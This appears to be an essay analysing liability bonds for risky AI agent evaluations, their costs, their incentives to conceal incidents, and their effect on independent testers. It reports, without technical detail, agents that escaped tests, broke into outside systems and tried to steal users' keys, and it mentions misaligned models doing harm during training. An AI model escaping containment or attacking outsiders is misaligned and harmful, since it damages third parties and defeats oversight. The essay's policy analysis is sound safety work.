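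A $100 million evaluation bond could follow a similar schedule. The regulator would hold all of it for a month while an independent reviewer examined the records, then release 60% if the reviewer found no unexplained contact with outsiders. It would release another 30% after six months and the last 10% after two years. At 2% a year, this would cost the tester about $800,000, compared with $4 million for keeping the whole bond in force for two years. But if a $25 million claim arrived in the ninth month, only $10 million would be left to pay it.

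The review matters more than the waiting period. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for months, although searching the records took only about a day. A bond that expired after 90 days could have been returned before anyone knew about the break-in. If a review finds a break-in, the regulator should keep enough money to cover it until the owners have replaced every stolen credential and someone has checked any altered software.

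Even a good review can't rule out later harm. During the RubyGems attack, agents tried to steal users' keys through a flaw that the registry fixed more than two months later, and it isn't clear whether they succeeded. An AI regulator can't inspect every computer an agent might have reached the way a mining inspector can check whether grass is growing on a hillside.

Public notice would help uncover damage before a bond is returned. A mine operator seeking its bond back must advertise for four weeks and write to neighbouring landowners, and people whose legal interests might suffer have 30 days to object. An AI tester may not know whom its agents affected, so the regulator could instead publish the network addresses and false identities the tester's agents used and give companies time to search their own logs for them.

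Long release periods could discourage sureties. When OSMRE, the federal agency that oversees coal mining, wrote its rules in 1983, a commenter told it that surety bonds would not be generally available while liability lasted so long and release was so burdensome. That was only one commenter's view, but sureties have even less experience with escaped agents than with coal mines.

The mining bond also covers less than an evaluation bond would. It pays only for restoring the land, and the operator carries separate insurance for injuries and property damage to others. A regulator could divide evaluation security in the same way. A small bond would guarantee that the tester keeps records, warns victims and removes what its agents left behind, and the main security would compensate outsiders. The regulator could return the small bond as soon as the tester had met those duties.

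### Whether a bond would reward silence

A tester that loses its bond by reporting an incident has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an agent breaks into a company that hasn't noticed. The company will lose $500,000 if the tester warns it now and $2 million otherwise. The tester must repay whatever the surety pays out on the $10 million bond. If the tester stays quiet, there is only a 10% chance that someone else will discover its role, so its expected loss is lower than if it reports the break-in.

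| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Tester forfeits the whole bond | $10 million | $1 million |
| Tester forfeits half if it reports promptly | $5 million | $1 million |
| Bond pays victims' losses only | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Victims' losses, plus a $5 million penalty for concealment | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Victims' losses, with inspections that raise the chance of discovery to 50% | $500,000 | $1 million |

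A discount for prompt reporting does not help here, because half the bond still costs far more than the risk of discovery. Paying only victims' losses brings the two costs much closer, and either a penalty or regular inspections would then make reporting cheaper. (The example leaves out reputation and conscience. Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, although they had noticed nothing.)

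A tester can avoid penalties for concealing incidents by not looking for them. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. In a bond law, that protection should cover fines but not compensation, so that victims are still paid when a tester reports an incident.

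The bond law would also need its own reporting duty. LawAI notes that California's SB 53 often wouldn't require a developer to report an agent that escaped and carried out a cyberattack, because most of the law's incident categories require physical harm. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the EU's AI Office, and LawAI thinks this may be partly due to uncertainty about what the EU AI Act covers.

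An agency that kept forfeited bonds would have the opposite incentive, to find violations too readily. The mining rules reduce this temptation by requiring the regulator to spend forfeited money on restoring the site and return any surplus to whoever paid it. If the money falls short, the operator owes the rest. An evaluation bond could likewise pay only for compensating victims and cleaning up after the agent. A tester whose reckless test harmed nobody would then lose none of its bond, so any punishment would have to be a separate fine, paid to the general treasury.

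Victims might also claim too much. A company with poor security could use a break-in to bill the tester for a much better system than it had. The agency could pay to restore the old system and leave the company to pay for improvements.

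## What a bond would do to the supply of evaluations

A bond would make dangerous agent evaluations more expensive. Testers run most of these evaluations voluntarily, so a tester that can't afford the fee, or gains too little from the result, can cancel the test. Some cancellations would be welcome because some tests are too risky for what they reveal, but a bond could also stop tests that society needs.

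The tester pays the whole fee for the bond, but much of the benefit of learning that a model is dangerous goes to others, such as the companies the model would otherwise have attacked. Developers gain from finding a danger early because they avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, but a bad result may also delay a release.

### A valuable test that nobody runs

Suppose a non-profit has a budget of $500,000 for a live evaluation of an unreleased model. The test has a 20% chance of revealing an ability that would otherwise cause $100 million in damage after release. If the developer fixes whatever the test reveals, the test prevents $20 million in damage on average. Assume the test also carries the same risks as the invented evaluation with losses of up to $100 billion, so it causes about $2.1 million in damage on average. After subtracting that damage and the budget, society gains about $17.4 million.

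Now the law requires a $1 billion bond, and a surety charges $1.6 million for 30 days. The fee is more than three times the non-profit's budget, so the non-profit cancels the test. The people the test would have protected could easily cover the fee between them, but they don't know that it would have protected them.

The fee isn't unreasonable, because the non-profit could not repay the surety after a large accident, so the surety would expect to lose about $1.1 million per test. The fee would rightly stop a test that prevented only $1 million of damage, since that test would do more harm than good, but it would also stop the valuable test.

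Developers could also stop a test by withholding the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, who says that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". AISI relies on voluntary access too, since it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). A developer that had to pay for the bond or help a surety inspect its systems might decide that outside testing wasn't worth the trouble.

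A government could make evaluations compulsory, but it would still have to consider the bond fee. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* summarises a proposed check for when to require an evaluation. The evaluation should provide meaningful information about the risk, there should be no less burdensome test that works equally well, and the information should justify the cost. The fee adds to the cost, so some evaluations that would otherwise pass the check would fail it.

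### How testers would respond

A legislature would hope that testers respond to the bond by isolating their evaluations better. If a good sandbox reduced the fee from $1.6 million to $200,000, a tester would save money as long as the sandbox cost less than $1.4 million.

A sealed test also needs realistic targets, which can be expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as the bond fee. One frontier developer suggested its model could look for flaws on the open internet instead. A bond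 would discourage that shortcut if the fee for a live test was high enough.

Testers could also save money by making tests less realistic, for example by giving the agent fewer tools or less time. The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The institute has found that tests with a fixed computing budget can underestimate what newer agents can do. A tester that paid for its bond out of its computing budget might wrongly conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

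Some testers would have time for fewer tests. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks with a model before release, and often share a single connection with a usage limit. If a surety took three days to inspect the sandbox, there might be little time left for the evaluation.

A bond law that covered only evaluations would also give developers a reason to relabel their tests. They could run the same hacking exercises as part of training, record the scores, and say that no evaluation took place. The danger to outsiders would be the same. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," says Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research. He expects a smart misaligned model to do damage during training or internal tests. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also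 warns that risks now emerge during development.

Tests could also move abroad. Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), warns of "sandbox shopping", in which companies choose the regulatory sandbox with the loosest rules and governments lower their standards to attract them. An evaluation is easier to move than a product trial because it needs no local customers.

### Which testers would stop first

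Large developers would barely notice the fee. At the rate reported for the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grows by $1.6 million about every 20 minutes. A week's delay would probably bother it more. A bond would therefore tend to shift testing from outsiders to the developers, who would be judging their own products.

Non-profits would be among the first to stop running these evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect liability alone to have a similar effect. Auditors have much less capital than developers, so they may turn down work on the highest-risk systems, where an independent check is most valuable. On top of that liability, a bond would add a fee and probably a demand for collateral.

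A developer could post the bond on a non-profit's behalf, but could then threaten to withdraw it after a critical report. To prevent this, the law could require the bond to cover every accredited tester the developer gives a model to, whatever the tester finds.

Academics would have similar problems. Brundage and colleagues see universities as a large source of new auditors, because many graduate students and professors already have the technical skills. But a research grant agreed before the bond law would not include money for the bond fee. Enforcement would also be difficult, since a student can download an open-weight model and run hacking exercises on it without telling anyone. A sensible law would exempt models below some level of capability, because otherwise ordinary coursework would be illegal without a bond.

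Government institutes have small budgets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, has an operating budget of $15 million, according to IFP, an American think tank. Ten bonds at $1.6 million each would cost more than that.

A bond might also pay nothing if a government institute runs the evaluation and is immune from lawsuits. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but not for policy choices that the law leaves to their discretion. In Laird v. Nelms (1972), a case about damage from a military plane's sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that the act does not allow strict liability claims either. If a US government institute's AI agent escaped despite proper care, the victim would have no claim for the bond to cover.

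An American victim of a British test would face a different obstacle. In Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia (2017), an American appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. The freight company in the earlier example might therefore have to sue AISI in Britain, where the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue government departments for negligence.

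If a legislature let a public body pay claims directly instead of posting a bond, the legislature would also have to waive any immunity the body has. Direct payment would not replace the surety's inspection, so AISI would also need an outside reviewer. It has said it intends to have METR review its July incident.

### Whether cyber tests need the internet

A bond that costs more for live tests would discourage testers from giving agents internet access. Security specialists disagree about whether that would be good. For a generation, technology companies have kept dangerous software in sandboxes with no connection to the outside, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

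Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, thinks realistic tests of some models may require controlled internet access, though Irregular sells such tests and so has a commercial interest. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks it is too late to contain the models because developers are already testing them online, "intentionally or not". Existing online testing is a reason to prepare for escapes, but it hardly justifies opening more internet connections.

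A tester can often choose something between a sealed sandbox and the open internet, such as copying the software an agent is likely to need onto a local server or allowing connections only to approved sites. When the July incident happened, AISI already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except those on its cyber ranges. It is now adding them to the ranges, and staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

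Limiting an agent's internet access matters most when the agent fails, because the tester can't tell whether it lacked the skill or only the right tool. An agent that completes an attack despite the limits has shown that it can do at least that much. A regulator could therefore ask testers to start with restricted access and charge them the higher fee only if they still need a live test afterwards.

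### AISI's pause and restart

AISI provides the best evidence of what safer testing requires. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to tighten internet controls, monitor each run as it happens, and improve test design before resuming them. The design work includes checking that an agent can solve the task in the intended way, because some of the July instructions had wrongly suggested that the agent could not.

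On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced that it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Several of its teams had worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. AISI did not say how much the work cost. A small non-profit would not have had several teams to spare, and a commercial contractor might have lost its customers during the pause.

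It is hard to say how much testing Britain lost to the pause because AISI was also losing access to models. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI might have missed the early tests even if July's exercise had gone perfectly. The Trump administration later reversed its request, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

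AISI's work still seems informative under the new controls. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in early December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range the institute had built. This is some evidence that a tester can tighten its safeguards and still discover what a model can do.

AISI made these changes without a bond. A bond might have led it to make them before the incident, if the surety had asked why nobody was watching the runs. But the same $1.6 million could have paid for monitoring, and an institute with a fixed budget might have had to choose between monitoring and a bond.

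### Rules for other risky experiments

European clinical trials show that compulsory cover can be expensive even when claims are rare. A 2001 directive required insurance or another form of indemnity for every drug trial. In 2012 the European Commission reported that insurance fees for industry sponsors had since risen by 800%, and that administrative costs for non-commercial sponsors had nearly doubled. It found no evidence that injuries to participants had become more frequent or more costly.

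Applications for trials fell by 25% between 2007 and 2011. The directive also added a lot of paperwork, and the Commission did not blame the directive for the whole decline, so the figures can't show how many trials insurance alone prevented. The Commission proposed that each country run its own compensation scheme. The schemes would be free for trials not meant to win approval for a medicine, which would have helped academics most.

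The final regulation did not require such schemes, but its Article 76 makes a smaller concession for "low-intervention" trials, which mostly study approved medicines and add little to the risk of normal treatment. Countries cannot demand extra cover for such a trial if an existing compensation system covers the possible harm. A bond law could similarly exempt an evaluation that added little to the risks of a model already on sale.

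Switzerland has a rule closer to an evaluation bond, because the possible victims include neighbours who never agreed to take part. Its Gene Technology Act lets the government require those who release genetically modified organisms to guarantee their liability through insurance or other means. The government can fix the amount in advance or let officials set it case by case.

Liability cover was only one of the costs of running field trials with modified crops in Switzerland. Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues (2011) found that for every euro spent on research, another 78 cents went on security, 31 cents on biosafety and 17 cents on government oversight, so the precautions cost more than the research. Their figures don't show the cost of liability cover separately. An AI tester might likewise find that containment, monitoring and record-keeping cost more than the bond, and a legislature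 should add up all of these costs before deciding what a small tester can afford.

In the United States, non-profit educational institutions that run reactors don't have to buy the nuclear liability insurance that power companies carry. Instead, the federal government agrees to cover a university's liability above $250,000, up to $500 million. This lets a university run a small reactor without buying a policy it couldn't afford, and victims can still be compensated.

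This arrangement leaves the university with little to lose financially, so the arrangement relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license and inspect the reactor. No comparable agency licenses AI evaluations. If the government offered testers the same indemnity today, they would lose much of their financial reason to be careful, and no inspections would replace it.

One proposal for research on dangerous pathogens deals directly with the gap between who pays and who benefits. In *Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2016), Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie suggest charging for the risk of experiments that could start a pandemic, such as making a flu virus more transmissible. Either an independent body would estimate the expected damage, or the laboratory would have to buy liability insurance and the insurer would set the price. The laboratory would include the charge in its grant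 application, so the funder could compare the scientific value of the work with its full cost to society.

In the invented case, the non-profit would ask its funder for $2.6 million (the $500,000 budget plus $2.1 million for the expected damage). A funder that cared about the public benefit would pay that for a test worth $20 million but not for one worth $1 million. This approach works only if the funder has enough money and the risk can be reasonably estimated. For flu experiments, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year, so a charge based on the highest estimate would be 700 times one based on the lowest. Estimates for escaped agents could vary just as much.

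### How a bond law could protect useful tests

The simplest remedy would be to require bonds only for live evaluations. Most testing could continue as before, and testers would have a strong reason to use sandboxes. But of the four testers whose agents targeted outsiders, only AISI would have needed a bond, because the others were running isolated evaluations. A better rule would reduce the bond for an isolated test only after an independent party had tried to escape the sandbox.

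Scaling the bond by access would be more precise. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has published a matrix grading the risks of giving evaluators different levels of access to a model. Permission to change a model's internals is especially dangerous because an attacker could use it to corrupt the model undetected, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Because the matrix deals with harm to the model, a bond would also need a scale for the harm the model could do to others, based on the networks, passwords and tools the agent receives.

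Regulators could offer a lower fee to testers that follow published guidance. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to give agents passwords that expire quickly, practise emergency shutdowns, and work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the agent or the model's own safeguards. An inspector could check most of these measures within a day.

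Non-profits could also share a bond, but this could only reduce the $500,000 of the $1.6 million fee that pays the surety for tying up its capital. The other $1.1 million or so covers expected claims, which pooling can't reduce. Better containment would help more. If it made every kind of accident ten times less likely, expected claims would fall to about $110,000 per test, which a non-profit with a $500,000 budget might be able to afford.

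A public subsidy could be good value for tests that remained too expensive. Paying the full $1.6 million fee would allow a test worth more than ten times as much to go ahead. The government could raise the money through a levy on frontier developers, since they create the need for the tests. But the government would have to choose which tests to support, and a developer might lobby against one that could embarrass it.

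Public indemnity would cost the government less at first, because the government would pay only after an accident. Tran proposes that governments compensate people harmed in AI regulatory sandboxes without requiring them to prove fault, as many countries do for vaccine injuries. The argument is that a government shares responsibility for the result of an experiment it designs and supervises. That argument would apply to an evaluation the government had asked for, but it is weaker for one a developer chose to run for its own benefit.

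Any indemnity should depend on the tester taking proper precautions. Brundage and colleagues would similarly limit legal protection for auditors to those who follow established good practice. They also warn against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable. If the government protected a non-profit from claims over an escaped agent, it would therefore have to pay the victims itself or make the developer pay.

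The most promising remedy is to require the bond for training and releasing a model, so that a developer saves nothing by skipping a test. The developer would keep the bond in force from the start of a large training run until it retired the model, and the bond would cover every evaluation in between. A developer could not then avoid the bond by relabelling an evaluation as training. Weil's proposed annual insurance would have the same advantage.

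For the fee to encourage testing, the surety would have to charge more for an untested model than the developer expects to pay on average after testing. Suppose a surety charges $8 million a year if tests show that a model is fairly safe and $20 million if they show that it is dangerous, and the developer thinks the two results equally likely. If the surety charges $12 million for an untested model, testing raises the average fee to $14 million, so the developer has a reason not to test. If it charges $20 million for an untested model, testing saves the developer $6 million on average. A careful surety might charge that much anyway, since a developer that refuses to test may expect bad results.

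The developer's bond could also cover outside testers. The non-profit in the hypothetical case would then not need its own bond and could run its evaluation for $500,000. But tests of an open-weight model from a foreign developer that had never posted a bond would still need a subsidy or a public indemnity.
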